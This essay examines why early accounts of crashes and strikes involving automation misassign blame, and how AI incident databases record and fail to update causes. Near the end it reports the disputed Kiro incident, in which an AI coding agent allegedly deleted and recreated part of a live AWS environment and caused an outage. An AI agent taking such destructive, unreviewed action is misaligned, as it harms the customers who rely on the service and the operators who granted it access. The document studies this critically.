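Tesla had an obvious interest in what it said about Katy, and its main claim was correct. Its interest is a reason to check the claim rather than assume it is false. Selective disclosure is the harder problem, because a company that publishes crash data only when they clear its product can mislead people without making a false statement. The public would then hear only about the crashes in which the driver was at fault. Tesla published the pedal reading from Katy in three days, while the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case had to hire an expert to get their data. The contrast is uncomfortable, but two crashes are too few to show that Tesla discloses selectively.

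Ryan Zehl, the lawyer for Avila's family, said that Tesla's cars send a "collision snapshot" to the company's servers after a serious crash. "We would like to see it. We don't have it," he told ABC News (*Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode*, 2026). The server copy matters most when the car's own storage is gone, as it was after the crash in Spring. The event data recorder in that car happened to survive the fire. Without it, the strongest evidence about the final seconds might have been whatever data Tesla chose to provide.

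The car's data storage survived the Katy crash, and county investigators had the crash data within two weeks. What Butler and Tesla each said about the accelerator can therefore be checked against that data.

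## Why first accounts go wrong

The NTSB corrected the first account of the Katy crash in 26 days. Other corrections took up to two years. The times in the table start from the first account that named or implied a cause.

| Case | Who spoke first | What they blamed | What later evidence showed | Time | What changed the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Erebus, 1979 | Chief accident inspector, after a denial by the airline | The captain's decision to fly low | The airline had moved the route without telling the crew | 10 months | The captain's family, whose testimony fitted the flight recorder |
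| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The Pentagon | An aircraft descending like an attacker | A climbing airliner that the ship's crew misidentified | Under 2 months | The ship's data tapes |
| Tornado, 2003 | UK Ministry of Defence | Nothing: it named the Patriot battery but gave no reason | Loose software rules, a transponder fault, isolation and training | 14 months | A board of inquiry |
| Santiago, 2013 | Heads of Adif and Renfe | The driver | The driver, and a curve without automatic protection | 2 years | A technical study for the court |
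| Circle Line, 2016 | SMRT and the LTA | Interference from outside the railway | Faulty hardware on one train | 9 weeks | A log of emergency stops and a test run |
| Uber, San Francisco, 2016 | Uber | The operator | Mapping software | 10 weeks | Leaked company documents |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Police chief | The pedestrian | Software that never recognised her and an operator who wasn't watching | 2 months for the software | The car's logs |
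| Lion Air 610, 2018 | Boeing | A bad sensor, maintenance and the crew | All of these, plus software that relied on one sensor | 1 year | Flight recorder and design records |
| Spring, 2021 | Constable | A car with nobody driving | A drunk driver who moved to the back after the crash | 6 months | A home camera and the car's data recorder |
| Cruise, 2023 | Fire department, then Cruise | The robotaxi, then only the driver of another car | The other car hit her first, and the robotaxi then dragged her | 3 weeks | The full video |
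| Katy, 2026 | Constable, quoting the driver | The car on autopilot | The driver had overridden it with the accelerator | 26 days | The car's data |

### What the cases share and where they differ

Most of the people who gave the first accounts lacked evidence that already existed. The people involved in the accident were visible at once, such as a driver trapped in his cab, two bodies in a burnt car, or a woman on a dark road, but the machine's actions were stored in a recorder or log that investigators needed weeks to read. In seven of the eleven cases, most of the evidence that corrected the first account came from such records.

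Many of the speakers also had a stake in the answer. Boeing, the Pentagon, the two Spanish rail companies, SMRT, Uber and Cruise made mistakes or omissions that favoured themselves. So did the Katy driver, whose claim the constable passed on. Speakers with no obvious stake made errors both for and against the automation. The New Zealand inspector blamed pilots, the Tempe police chief thought the car was probably not at fault, and the constable in Spring was confident that nobody had been driving.

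The first accounts went wrong in different ways. Those of Iran Air 655 and the Spring crash got the facts wrong, while the early account of Santiago was right about the driver's error but gave too little weight to everything else. The Circle Line authorities made an honest mistake and said they were unsure. Cruise's statement began as an honest mistake and became a misleading omission within hours. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to cover all eleven cases, and each of the usual explanations fits some cases but not others.

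### The moral crumple zone

The best-known explanation is the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest person takes the blame for the failure of a whole system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blaming someone who had little control over the technology protects the technology's reputation, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

Elish's main examples predate self-driving cars. In 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. When the regulator's report came out,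 an Associated Press story began with the operators' mistakes and left the poor design of control rooms until the end.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, followed a similar course. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which were of a type Airbus had begun replacing, though not yet on this aircraft. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. At extreme angles, the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training among the causes, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots.

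Elish thinks crumple zones are more likely right after a highly publicised accident and when the operator seems to have had a chance to step in, so not every automated system produces one. For example, the press blamed the computer when the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The public heard about the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already spent months on the cause. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong, apart from patients who felt pain.

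With those conditions added, the idea fits Lion Air and the red lights run by Uber's cars well. It partly fits Santiago, although that driver had full control of his brakes. Elish also applies it to Tempe, noting that the police chief said of the operator, "I won't rule out the potential to file charges". But the chief mainly attributed the crash to the pedestrian, and the later evidence against the operator was strong.

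The other cases don't fit this pattern well. After the Iran Air shootdown, the Pentagon at first defended both the console operators and their equipment. The Circle Line trains had no drivers to blame. In Spring and Katy, the first accounts blamed the car and overlooked the person's role.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the reverse tendency in incidents involving autonomous vehicles, where "blame often falls on the software". It also gives an extreme example of the crumple zone, though it doesn't use that term. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office showed money missing from branches, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The people in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were stealing than that the computer system was faulty. Presumably nobody would trust a self-driving car that much, which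 may be one reason the software is so often blamed after road incidents.

### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told only some of them how it ended. Those who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

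Knowing the outcome also changes how professionals judge one another. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. They wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points.

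Fatal accidents are all at the severe end of that scale, so hindsight probably contributed to the harsh view of the crews at Erebus and on Lion Air 610. An inspector who knows there is a volcano behind the cloud will find it hard to picture the flat white plain the pilots saw. The Lion Air pilots had not read about MCAS, but to anyone who has, the cutout switches on the 737 MAX look like an obvious answer.

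However, hindsight should have made the Tempe crash look easier to prevent, yet the police chief said it would have been hard to avoid. Hindsight also does not explain Spring or Katy, where the mistake was about who had been driving. It better explains why people misjudge how much a cause mattered than why they get facts wrong. It can also bias readers against a machine, because anyone who reads a second-by-second log of Uber's software already knows what the "unknown object" will turn out to be.

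### First and second stories

David Woods and Richard Cook, who study safety in medicine and other risky work, describe a similar problem in *A Tale of Two Stories* (1998), written with Charlotte Miller. They call the quick account of an accident the first story. It starts from the bad outcome, goes back to the nearest human action that could have prevented it if done differently, and stops there. The second story explains why that action made sense at the time, what pressures and equipment shaped it, and how people in the same job usually prevent the same accident.

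The first story about the Erebus crash was that the captain flew too low. The second story was that earlier crews had flown just as low, but over sea ice, and that the airline had advertised those low flights. The second story of the Santiago derailment includes thousands of trains whose drivers braked in time with no sign to remind them.

The contrast is more useful for advising investigators than for predicting what they will find. The early account of the Spring crash was that the car drove itself into a tree, and the final account was that a drunk man drove too fast. More investigation made the story simpler, and the same may happen with the Katy crash. An investigator who assumed that the deeper explanation always lies beyond the operator would have got the Spring crash wrong.

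### Legal and commercial interest

Self-interest is the explanation that best fits the cases in the table, since every company and government with a stake got the cause wrong in a way that suited it. Permits and contracts can depend on the stated cause, and an early admission can come up later in a lawsuit.

But these organisations did not necessarily lie. SMRT had an interest in finding an outside cause, but it still tested that theory fairly. A company's engineers know how their product should work, so even honest engineers tend to look for the fault elsewhere first. An interested party can also be right. Tesla had as much at stake in Katy as Uber had in San Francisco, and the data supported Tesla's main claim.

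A source's stake in how an accident is explained is a reasonable guide to what its statement may have left out, but it is weak evidence that the statement is false. Most of what Boeing wrote in November 2018, for example, was accurate.

### The Minab school and the news value of AI

A death caused by a machine acting by itself is a bigger story than one caused by a driver, so reporters and critics have their own reason to suspect AI. The clearest recent case is the strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children.

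A week later, President Donald Trump told reporters, "It was done by Iran." Two days after that, he said he didn't know enough about it. Critics of the war instead suspected Claude, an AI model that the US military had reportedly used in the capture of Venezuela's president. Its maker, Anthropic, was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary asking about the use of AI in the strikes.

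On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings of a military investigation. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A fence put up some time between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the base, and satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target, and officers at US Central Command used that data to set the coordinates. Investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, but officials told the newspaper that this was unlikely and that the mistake was probably ordinary human error.

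A week later, Albergotti (2026) went further in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* and called the early speculation about AI wrong. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this was a fixed site of the kind analysts list years in advance. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

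That view had a good precedent that did not involve AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had relied on outdated maps.

The account changed again in September, when Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased investigation, citing officials familiar with it. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the investigation found a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. At least some analysts had noticed that the site had changed, but nobody had entered this in the main targeting database.

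Both versions depend on anonymous officials, but the September one deserves more weight because it describes the results of a long inquiry rather than an impression from its first weeks. It also suggests that the question "humans or AI?" is badly framed. A correct database entry would have taken the school off the list whatever software the planners used, and a slower check by people might still have caught the wrong entry. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces used an AI-enabled targeting platform called Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Former officials told him that AI systems in the war had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. The Navy reached much the same conclusion about Aegis in 1988. Both conclusions are weak because a system that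 produces targets faster than people can check them has a design problem even if nothing in it breaks.

The headlines went beyond the evidence, both in clearing AI and in blaming it. Albergotti cleared AI in a March headline. In September, Erfan (2026) titled a newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, although the Pentagon had published nothing and the newsletter's first paragraphs listed outdated intelligence and staff cuts as well as AI.

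The companies that supply the software also have an interest in where the blame falls. Amnesty International USA complained that Anthropic's chief executive had admitted not knowing whether or how the military had used his company's software to choose targets, yet "was quick to shift blame to the military". Saying that a human made the final decision may be accurate, but it is also convenient for the supplier.

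The government's silence allowed all of this. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had neither accepted blame nor released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. An official quoted by KEYT, a Californian television station, said that investigators had submitted their findings in April and attributed the delay to the need to look further into failures that went back years. That is a fair reason to withhold a full report, but not to withhold the basic fact of who fired.

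The remedy depends on which cause people identify. Planners should rely less on AI if it misled them, but more automation might help if the database was out of date. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to check targets against services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. The findings reported in September support both better records and more time for review, and neither would be enough alone.

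News value explains the early suspicion of AI in Minab, and it probably helped spread the story of the empty driver's seat in Spring. It explains less about official accounts. No American official is known to have blamed AI for the school strike in the first weeks, and the constable in Spring was drawing a conclusion from the two bodies rather than seeking publicity.

### Experiments on blame

Psychologists have tried to measure whether people prefer to blame the human or the machine, and their results seem to conflict.

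In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver in control and a secondary driver who could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore be too lenient with faulty software.

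Beckers, Siebert and colleagues tested something closer to Elish's idea in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022). Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash, but they still mainly blamed the driver.

*Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) found a bias against automation in crashes of cars that a person and an automated system operated together. Participants judged the automation more harshly for causing a crash than they judged the person for causing one with the same consequences.

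More recently, *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that people will blame an automated car that did nothing wrong. Its three experiments described accidents in which another road user was at fault, and participants held the maker of the blameless car more liable if the car was automated. The reason seems to be that an automated car stands out, so people think about what it might have done differently, which they rarely do for an ordinary car that somebody else has hit.

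Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different things. Awad and colleagues looked at how people divide blame within one crash when the human and the machine have both failed. Liu and Du compared two crashes, one caused by a human failure and one by a machine failure. Both results could be true, because people may be harsher on a machine that fails alone but lenient when a person should have stepped in. This would fit Tempe, where only the operator faced charges, and Katy, where the public first heard that the car had failed by itself.

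Some of the conflict remains. Awad and colleagues also tested crashes with a single mistake and did not find that people were harsher on machines, whereas Liu and Du did. Small differences in the scenarios could explain the different results. A study that ran both designs on the same participants could test this.

These experiments also leave out the hardest part of a real accident, which is working out who made which mistake. The researchers told the participants this, but a constable at the roadside has to guess it before anybody can assign blame. The results may explain why people readily accept a wrong account, but they do little to explain how the account came to be wrong.

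### Why corrected accounts keep their influence

A correction often fails to undo the first account, even among people who remember the correction. Johnson and Seifert (1994) showed this in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, using a fictional warehouse fire. Participants read a series of short reports. An early report listed cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet near where the fire began, and a later one corrected this, stating that the closet had been empty.

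Participants then answered questions about the fire, such as why there had been so much smoke. Many who could recall the correction still relied on the paint and gas in their answers. They had accepted that the closet was empty, but they had no other cause for the fire, so they went back to the original one. The correction worked much better when the reports also gave evidence of another cause, arson.

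This suggests that "Autopilot was not steering" is a weak correction by itself. The NTSB's final report on Spring did better because it explained who had been driving, why he lost control and how he ended up in the back seat. The preliminary report on Katy disproved the claim that the car had been driving itself but could not explain why the driver's foot was on the pedal, so many people will probably keep blaming Autopilot until the NTSB publishes a cause.

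To make a correction last, investigators would have to replace the mistaken cause with another, but they are right not to announce a cause early.

### The objection that operators do make mistakes

Operators often do make the mistakes people accuse them of, and careful investigators often confirm it. This is the main objection to the view that "human error" is usually a lazy answer. In *People or Systems?* (2009), the human factors researcher Richard Holden reviewed the NTSB's findings on 27 major airline accidents and found that the agency had attributed nearly all of them at least partly to people, most often the crew. For road crashes, Kahn and colleagues quote the transport researcher David Zipper, who says that American officials and news outlets frequently attribute 94% of crashes solely to human error.

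Given that record, a police officer who blames the driver on the first night will usually agree with the final report. Elish concedes that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse.

Holden replies that the official findings may share the bias, because investigators also tend to explain events by what somebody did rather than by the situation that person was in. If so, agreement between the first account and the final report proves less than it seems to, because both could have stopped at the same cause. *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on the design of number-entry devices, similarly argues that a search for causes has to stop somewhere and typically stops at a human operator. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* summarises the psychologist James Reason's view that blaming individuals is easier and more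 satisfying than blaming institutions.

Official investigations provide examples of this. New Zealand's chief inspector looked for the last link in the chain of events and identified the captain. Spain's investigators named the driver's phone call as the only contributory cause and left out the missing protection. But a critic could use Holden's reply to dismiss any finding against an operator. In Spring, the finding depends on a bent steering wheel, a blood test and a pedal reading, and sympathy for operators doesn't change that evidence. The French and American agencies that objected to Ethiopia's 737 MAX report thought its investigators had paid too little attention to the crew.

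*Unreliable numbers* points out that a badly designed device can mishandle an operator's attempt to correct a mistake, then record the result as what the operator told it to do. The log then makes a design fault look like operator error. A pedal reading of 100% likewise comes from a sensor that could be wrong, so it has to be checked. In Katy, county investigators also examined the car and found no mechanical problems, which makes a false reading unlikely.

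The most sensible response dates from 1974, when the aviation safety pioneer Jerome Lederer, whom Elish quotes, objected that "pilot error" does not explain why an accident happened. He wanted to divide it into kinds, including errors induced by the aircraft's design, errors from ignorance, and deliberate acts against good practice. The Vincennes operator who reported a descent would then belong largely under design, Captain Collins under ignorance of a changed route, and the drunk driver in Spring under deliberate acts. All three made mistakes, but telling the operator to behave better would have dealt with most of the problem only in Spring.

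## How AI incident databases record cause today

Researchers comparing AI accidents often start with a public database. Someone writing an entry in the first days after an accident has little information beyond the first public account, and the entry keeps that account until someone updates it. One database still listed the wrong cause for the 2021 crash in Spring, Texas, almost four years after the NTSB's final report.

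### Who runs the databases and who writes the entries

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, created the AI Incident Database (AIID) and reviews every report submitted to it, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's page *How is AI harming us?*. Each report is a source, such as a news story or a court filing. Editors group the reports on one event under a numbered incident and write a title and short description for it. They leave the reports as published but can rewrite the title and description at any time.

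The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, uses software for most of this work. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes its news from Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD built an AI system to find AI incidents and sort them by country, industry, severity and type of harm. Each entry has a summary and a paragraph explaining why the event counts as an incident or a hazard, both labelled "AI generated".

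The AIAAIC Repository is an independent project started in 2019 by Charlie Pownall, a British communications adviser. AIAAIC stands for "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies". Contributors write the entries from news stories and other public sources. Because the repository also covers controversies, a public dispute over whether an algorithm caused harm can be enough for an entry, even if it turns out that the algorithm did not.

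### Spring: nine reports from 2021

On 15 April 2026, the AI Incident Database's record of the Spring crash, *Incident 337*, listed nine reports, all from 2021 and none from the NTSB. The title said the Tesla was "on ACC" (adaptive cruise control), and the description said it was "reportedly traveling" at high speed with ACC on. The NTSB had ruled out the cruise control in February 2023 and attributed the crash to a drunk driver. A machine-translated Japanese copy from early December 2026, *インシデント 337*, still had the same nine reports and the same claim.

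Four of the nine reports cover objections from Tesla or Elon Musk to the constable's account, so their readers would learn that the cause was in dispute but not how the dispute ended. An editor could have found the answer without reading the NTSB's report, because Fortune (2023) reported that investigators had apparently solved the mystery of the empty driver's seat.

### Katy in two databases

The AI Incident Database handled the first account of the Katy crash much better. By 23 June 2026, four days after the crash, its *Incident 1552* had one report, a New York Times story whose headline began "Tesla Driver Using Autopilot Crashes Into Home". The editor, Daniel Atherton, instead wrote in the incident's title that the driver had "reportedly said" a driver-assistance mode was engaged. In the description, he added Tesla's reply that the driver had overridden the system with the accelerator.

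Both statements will remain true whatever the NTSB eventually finds, because the driver and Tesla did say these things, but a reader can't tell which of them was right. The AI Incident Database's *Home occupants*, a page listing incidents that harmed people in their homes, had the same description and the same single report on 3 August. By then the NTSB's preliminary report, which confirmed the override, had been out for 19 days. That is not a long delay for a small group of editors, and they may have added the report since.

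The record's tags were less accurate than its prose. They named "Tesla Autopilot" and "Automated driving systems", but the NTSB identified the feature as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is a driver assistance system. Anyone counting AIID incidents by system would therefore have put this crash under the wrong product and the wrong kind of automation.

The OECD's monitor gave the wrong cause for longer. On 25 November 2026, more than four months after the NTSB's preliminary report, the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Kills Woman in Texas Home* still described the death as "directly linked to the vehicle operating under Autopilot". The AI-generated summary described the car as "reportedly" in Autopilot mode, but the next paragraph, which explained why the crash was an AI incident, omitted that word. Neither paragraph mentioned the accelerator.

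The monitor's later entry, dated 30 June, covers fatal Tesla crashes in Texas (probably the Katy crash) and California. In the OECD's *Tesla AI-Driven Vehicle Crashes Spark Safety Concerns in the US* (2026), the generated text says it is "unclear if the AI system was active" but still classifies the event as an AI incident because the investigations and lawsuits "imply the AI system's role in the harm". This is bad reasoning, because investigators open a case when they don't yet know what happened, and anyone can file a lawsuit.

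Automation does not always produce this result. The OECD's *Tesla urged to revise emergency braking AI after fatal 2021 Paris crash* (2024) draws on the findings of BEA-TT, France's investigator of land transport accidents, and includes both the car's action and the driver's response. According to the entry, a Tesla taxi's emergency braking came on with no obstacle ahead, which prompted the driver to press the accelerator, and the car, travelling at 118 km/h, killed a cyclist.

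The Paris entry is dated November 2024, almost three years after the crash. Software that builds entries from clusters of news stories tends to treat an official finding as a new event. The monitor may also have a separate entry on the NTSB's Katy findings, but that would not help a reader who found only the first one.

### Records that hold the correction

The AIID's record of Uber's cars running red lights does contain the correction. In late November 2026 it had nine reports, including five news stories from 2017 that contradicted Uber's claim of human error. This is probably because the AIID opened to the public in 2020, so whoever compiled the record could collect the original story and its correction together. The Spring record, numbered in the 300s, probably dates from before the NTSB's final report, so an editor would have had to return to it to add the correction.

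The description of the Uber incident gives no cause, only that Uber's cars ran red lights during tests in San Francisco. Readers have to work out the rest from the headlines, and one of them, "Uber Denounces Traffic Light Laws After Self-Driving Car Runs Red Light", appears to belong to a satirical article. The record also dates the incident to August 2014, more than two years too early.

The AI Incident Database's record of the Lion Air crash gets the mechanism right. As of January 2026, its description attributed the crash to faulty sensor data and an automated system that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Yet the record listed 18 reports from 2018 and one from 2019, and none was the Indonesian investigators' final report. Early journalism was enough to get the mechanism right because the flight recorder data had come out within a month.

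The record has an entry on the second 737 MAX crash, marked "unreviewed", that quotes the Ethiopian investigators' probable cause at length. The American and French objections to that finding appear only as links in a list of sources, so a reader who doesn't follow them will think the matter is settled.

### The editors' guide of October 2026

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out how editors should make these decisions. It took effect long after most of the records above were created, so they can be judged against it, but their editors did not break its rules.

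An event qualifies as an incident only if it passes a "but-for" test, meaning the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system does not have to be the main cause. A crash in which an automated car fails to brake for a pedestrian meets the test even if the pedestrian also made a mistake. The test is close to ICAO's definition of a contributing factor and just as broad.

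The editor then chooses a baseline report, the main source for the new record. Atherton and McGregor put primary public documents first, including official investigations and court filings, and independent journalism second. They prefer the earliest report without a paywall only when the candidates are similar in quality and completeness. This order is sensible, but an editor who creates a record in the first week usually has no official finding to use, so the baseline will often be a news story about what the police said.

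Several rules cover what happens afterwards:

- Editors should add a later report to the same incident if it contributes important facts, an official document or a substantially different view.
- They should rewrite the description only if new information changes the essential event, the harm or the part that AI played.
- A note about a later development, such as an investigation or a correction, is always optional.
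- If later reporting undermines a core premise of the record, editors should revise it to reflect the uncertainty. If the evidence no longer supports AI involvement, they may have to reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection.

The last rule seems to apply to Spring, since the NTSB found no use of Autopilot and ruled out cruise control. Two months after the guide came out, the record had not changed. This may not be neglect, because Atherton and McGregor want editors to clean up old records in planned batches, with overconfident titles among the priorities. If the record were removed, though, people who remember the story about the empty driver's seat would search for it and find neither the claim nor the correction.

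The Katy crash is harder to fit into the rules. The driver had engaged the software and then overridden it. If he wanted to go faster, he might have crashed an ordinary car in the same way, and the crash would fail the but-for test. If he had stopped paying attention because the car was steering itself, the crash would pass. An editor had to decide in June 2026 whether to include it, long before the NTSB would name a probable cause.

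Editors apply the test for inclusion to what their sources report. This is the only practical method, but it means a first public account can get an event into the database without anyone having checked the machine's part in it.

### Labels for cause

The AI Incident Database also publishes classifications that let researchers sort incidents by cause. Its *List of taxonomies* describes one, Goals, Methods, and Failures, as covering the "technological and process factors producing an incident". It records what the system was for, what technology it used and how it failed. Annotators mark a factor as "known" when the reports establish it, and as "potential" when they infer it from expert knowledge.

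Labeling technical failures as "known" or "potential" is a good way to record doubt, because outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed. An annotator could list faulty object detection as a potential failure without claiming to have seen the logs. The labels seem less suited to doubt about who was in control, because a driver pressing the accelerator is not a technical failure of the AI.

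A second classification, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, has an "Entity" field that gives the main cause as AI, human or other. The AI Incident Database's page defining the field, *MIT*, lists 699 incidents under AI, 281 under human and 8 under other. Ambiguous cases belong under "other", so by this count fewer than one incident in a hundred has an unclear cause, which is hard to believe of a collection that depends so heavily on news stories.

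A version of Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet assigns these labels after summarising each incident and identifying the reported harms, according to an article by the AI Incident Database. The tool agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) found that several newer models reached or exceeded that level on the causal labels with the same instructions.

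These results are good evidence that the models read the sources carefully, but they don't show that the labels are true, because the models and the experts classified the same kind of material. By definition, the field records the cause that the sources present as the main one. Even a perfect reading of nine articles from 2021 would not reveal how much the driver in Spring had drunk.

The labels were broadly right in three of the cases above. They gave AI as the main cause for Uber's red lights and the Lion Air crash, and "human" for Spring. But the more detailed label for Spring was "overreliance and unsafe use", which means that somebody trusted an AI system too much, and the driver was not using one. By December 2026 a newer version of the classifier had reclassified the record and added a second label, "lack of capability or robustness", which is for AI systems that perform unreliably.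 The page showed that no person had corrected the result. The record now looked more like a machine failure than it had in April, although its nine reports were the same.

### Kiro: an outage that "user error" could have kept out

All of these events entered a database because somebody connected them with automation. An event may never be recorded there if its explanation leaves out the AI.

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services customers use to track their spending, reportedly stopped working in one region of mainland China for about 13 hours. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives the account the Financial Times published in February 2026. Amazon engineers allegedly let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the environment it was working in. The newspaper's sources were unnamed employees, according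 to a story in The Verge that the database keeps as *Report 7105*.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Somebody had set up a role with the wrong permissions, and the company argued that this could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. The two databases treated the disagreement differently. The AIID text below is from August 2026. The OECD text is from *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) and dates from November.

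| | Amazon | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Wrong permissions | Both accounts, each with "reportedly" | Kiro's actions were "central"; Amazon's denial noted |
| Was Kiro allowed to make changes? | Not addressed directly | Engineers allegedly allowed it | The changes were "unauthorized" |
| Number of outages | One; a second is "entirely false" | One | At least two |
| Effect on customers | No customer inquiries | Names AWS customers as the harmed party | Disrupted cost-management services |

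Amazon argues that the same kind of outage could happen without AI, but it does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The but-for test is whether this outage would have happened without Kiro. An engineer with the same excessive permissions might have made a small repair and left everything else alone. Both accounts could therefore be true, because the permissions may have allowed a destructive action that the agent then took.

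Neither side has published a log that would settle the question. The employees were anonymous, and Amazon has a commercial interest in Kiro's reputation. Among other remedies, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. That would guard against mistakes by either an engineer or an agent, so we can't infer from it which Amazon was more worried about.

The OECD's entry is dated 20 February, and the AIID created its record on 5 April. A Spanish-language copy from that day, the AI Incident Database's *Incidente 1442* (2026), had only The Verge's story attached, but its description already included Amazon's denial. The editors later added Amazon's statement as one of five reports. They treated the disputed cause fairly, but the automated label was less even-handed and gave AI as the main cause.

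If "user error" had been the only public explanation, there would probably be no record of the incident, because nobody would have submitted a permissions mistake to a database of AI incidents and software that searches the news for AI would have found nothing. The record exists because employees talked to a newspaper, which is also how the public learned about Uber's mapping software.

Even with Kiro's role established, the outage might not qualify under the new guide. Atherton and McGregor exclude ordinary outages unless they cause a documented consequence such as a significant financial loss. Amazon's claim that no customer asked about the interruption would count against including this one. The company's account could therefore keep the event out on two grounds, that AI was not responsible and that the outage did no significant harm.

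First accounts that wrongly blame AI are easier to correct than those that wrongly clear it. The Spring record gives the wrong cause, but anyone can find it, compare it with the NTSB's report and complain. An outage that a company attributes to user error has no entry to correct.

### Recording allegations without judging them

The AIID's editors have a reasonable defence, because their guide's governing principle is that the database records public allegations of harm and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". An incident's title summarises what sources support and is not a finding about liability or technical cause. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers to read the attached reports and warn against treating incident counts as safety rates.

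A few editors cannot do the work of the NTSB, which needs months, a laboratory and access to the car. If they ruled on causes themselves, they would often be wrong and would have to take sides in disputes such as Amazon's with its employees. In 2024 Kevin Paeth and colleagues, who included Atherton and McGregor, reviewed more than 750 AIID incidents. They concluded that uncertainty is unavoidable in AI incident reporting, and they wanted editors to plan for it, including uncertainty about cause.

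The defence works well for the AIID's records of Katy and Kiro, where the descriptions attribute each claim to the person or company that made it. It works less well for Spring, because readers can tell from "reportedly" that a claim is uncertain, but not who made it, when, or that investigators later rejected it. The title omits even that word. Editors could attach the NTSB's report without adjudicating the claim themselves, because the NTSB had already done that. The guide also lets editors directly state a formal finding by a regulator or court.

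The MIT labels also come close to assigning blame, because they name either the human or the AI as the main cause. A taxonomy policy on a test version of the AI Incident Database's website asks for categories that describe incidents "objectively without blaming implicated parties". The labels formally record only how the sources present the event, but a researcher who downloads them as a spreadsheet will see "AI" or "Human" without that qualification.

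The OECD can't make quite the same defence. Its entries carry a notice that the information does not represent the official views of the organisation or its members, and the title of a paper based on the monitor's data, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, attributes the incidents to media reports. But the entry on Katy presents Autopilot's role as fact rather than allegation, stating that an AI system's operation caused a death. The notice establishes only that this statement is not the OECD's official view.

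## How a database could record a cause that may change

A database can store each explanation of an accident as a dated claim from a named source, so an editor can record a cause without judging whether it is right. What the people and machines did can be recorded separately. When investigators publish a finding, an editor adds it as a new claim and changes the status of the old ones.

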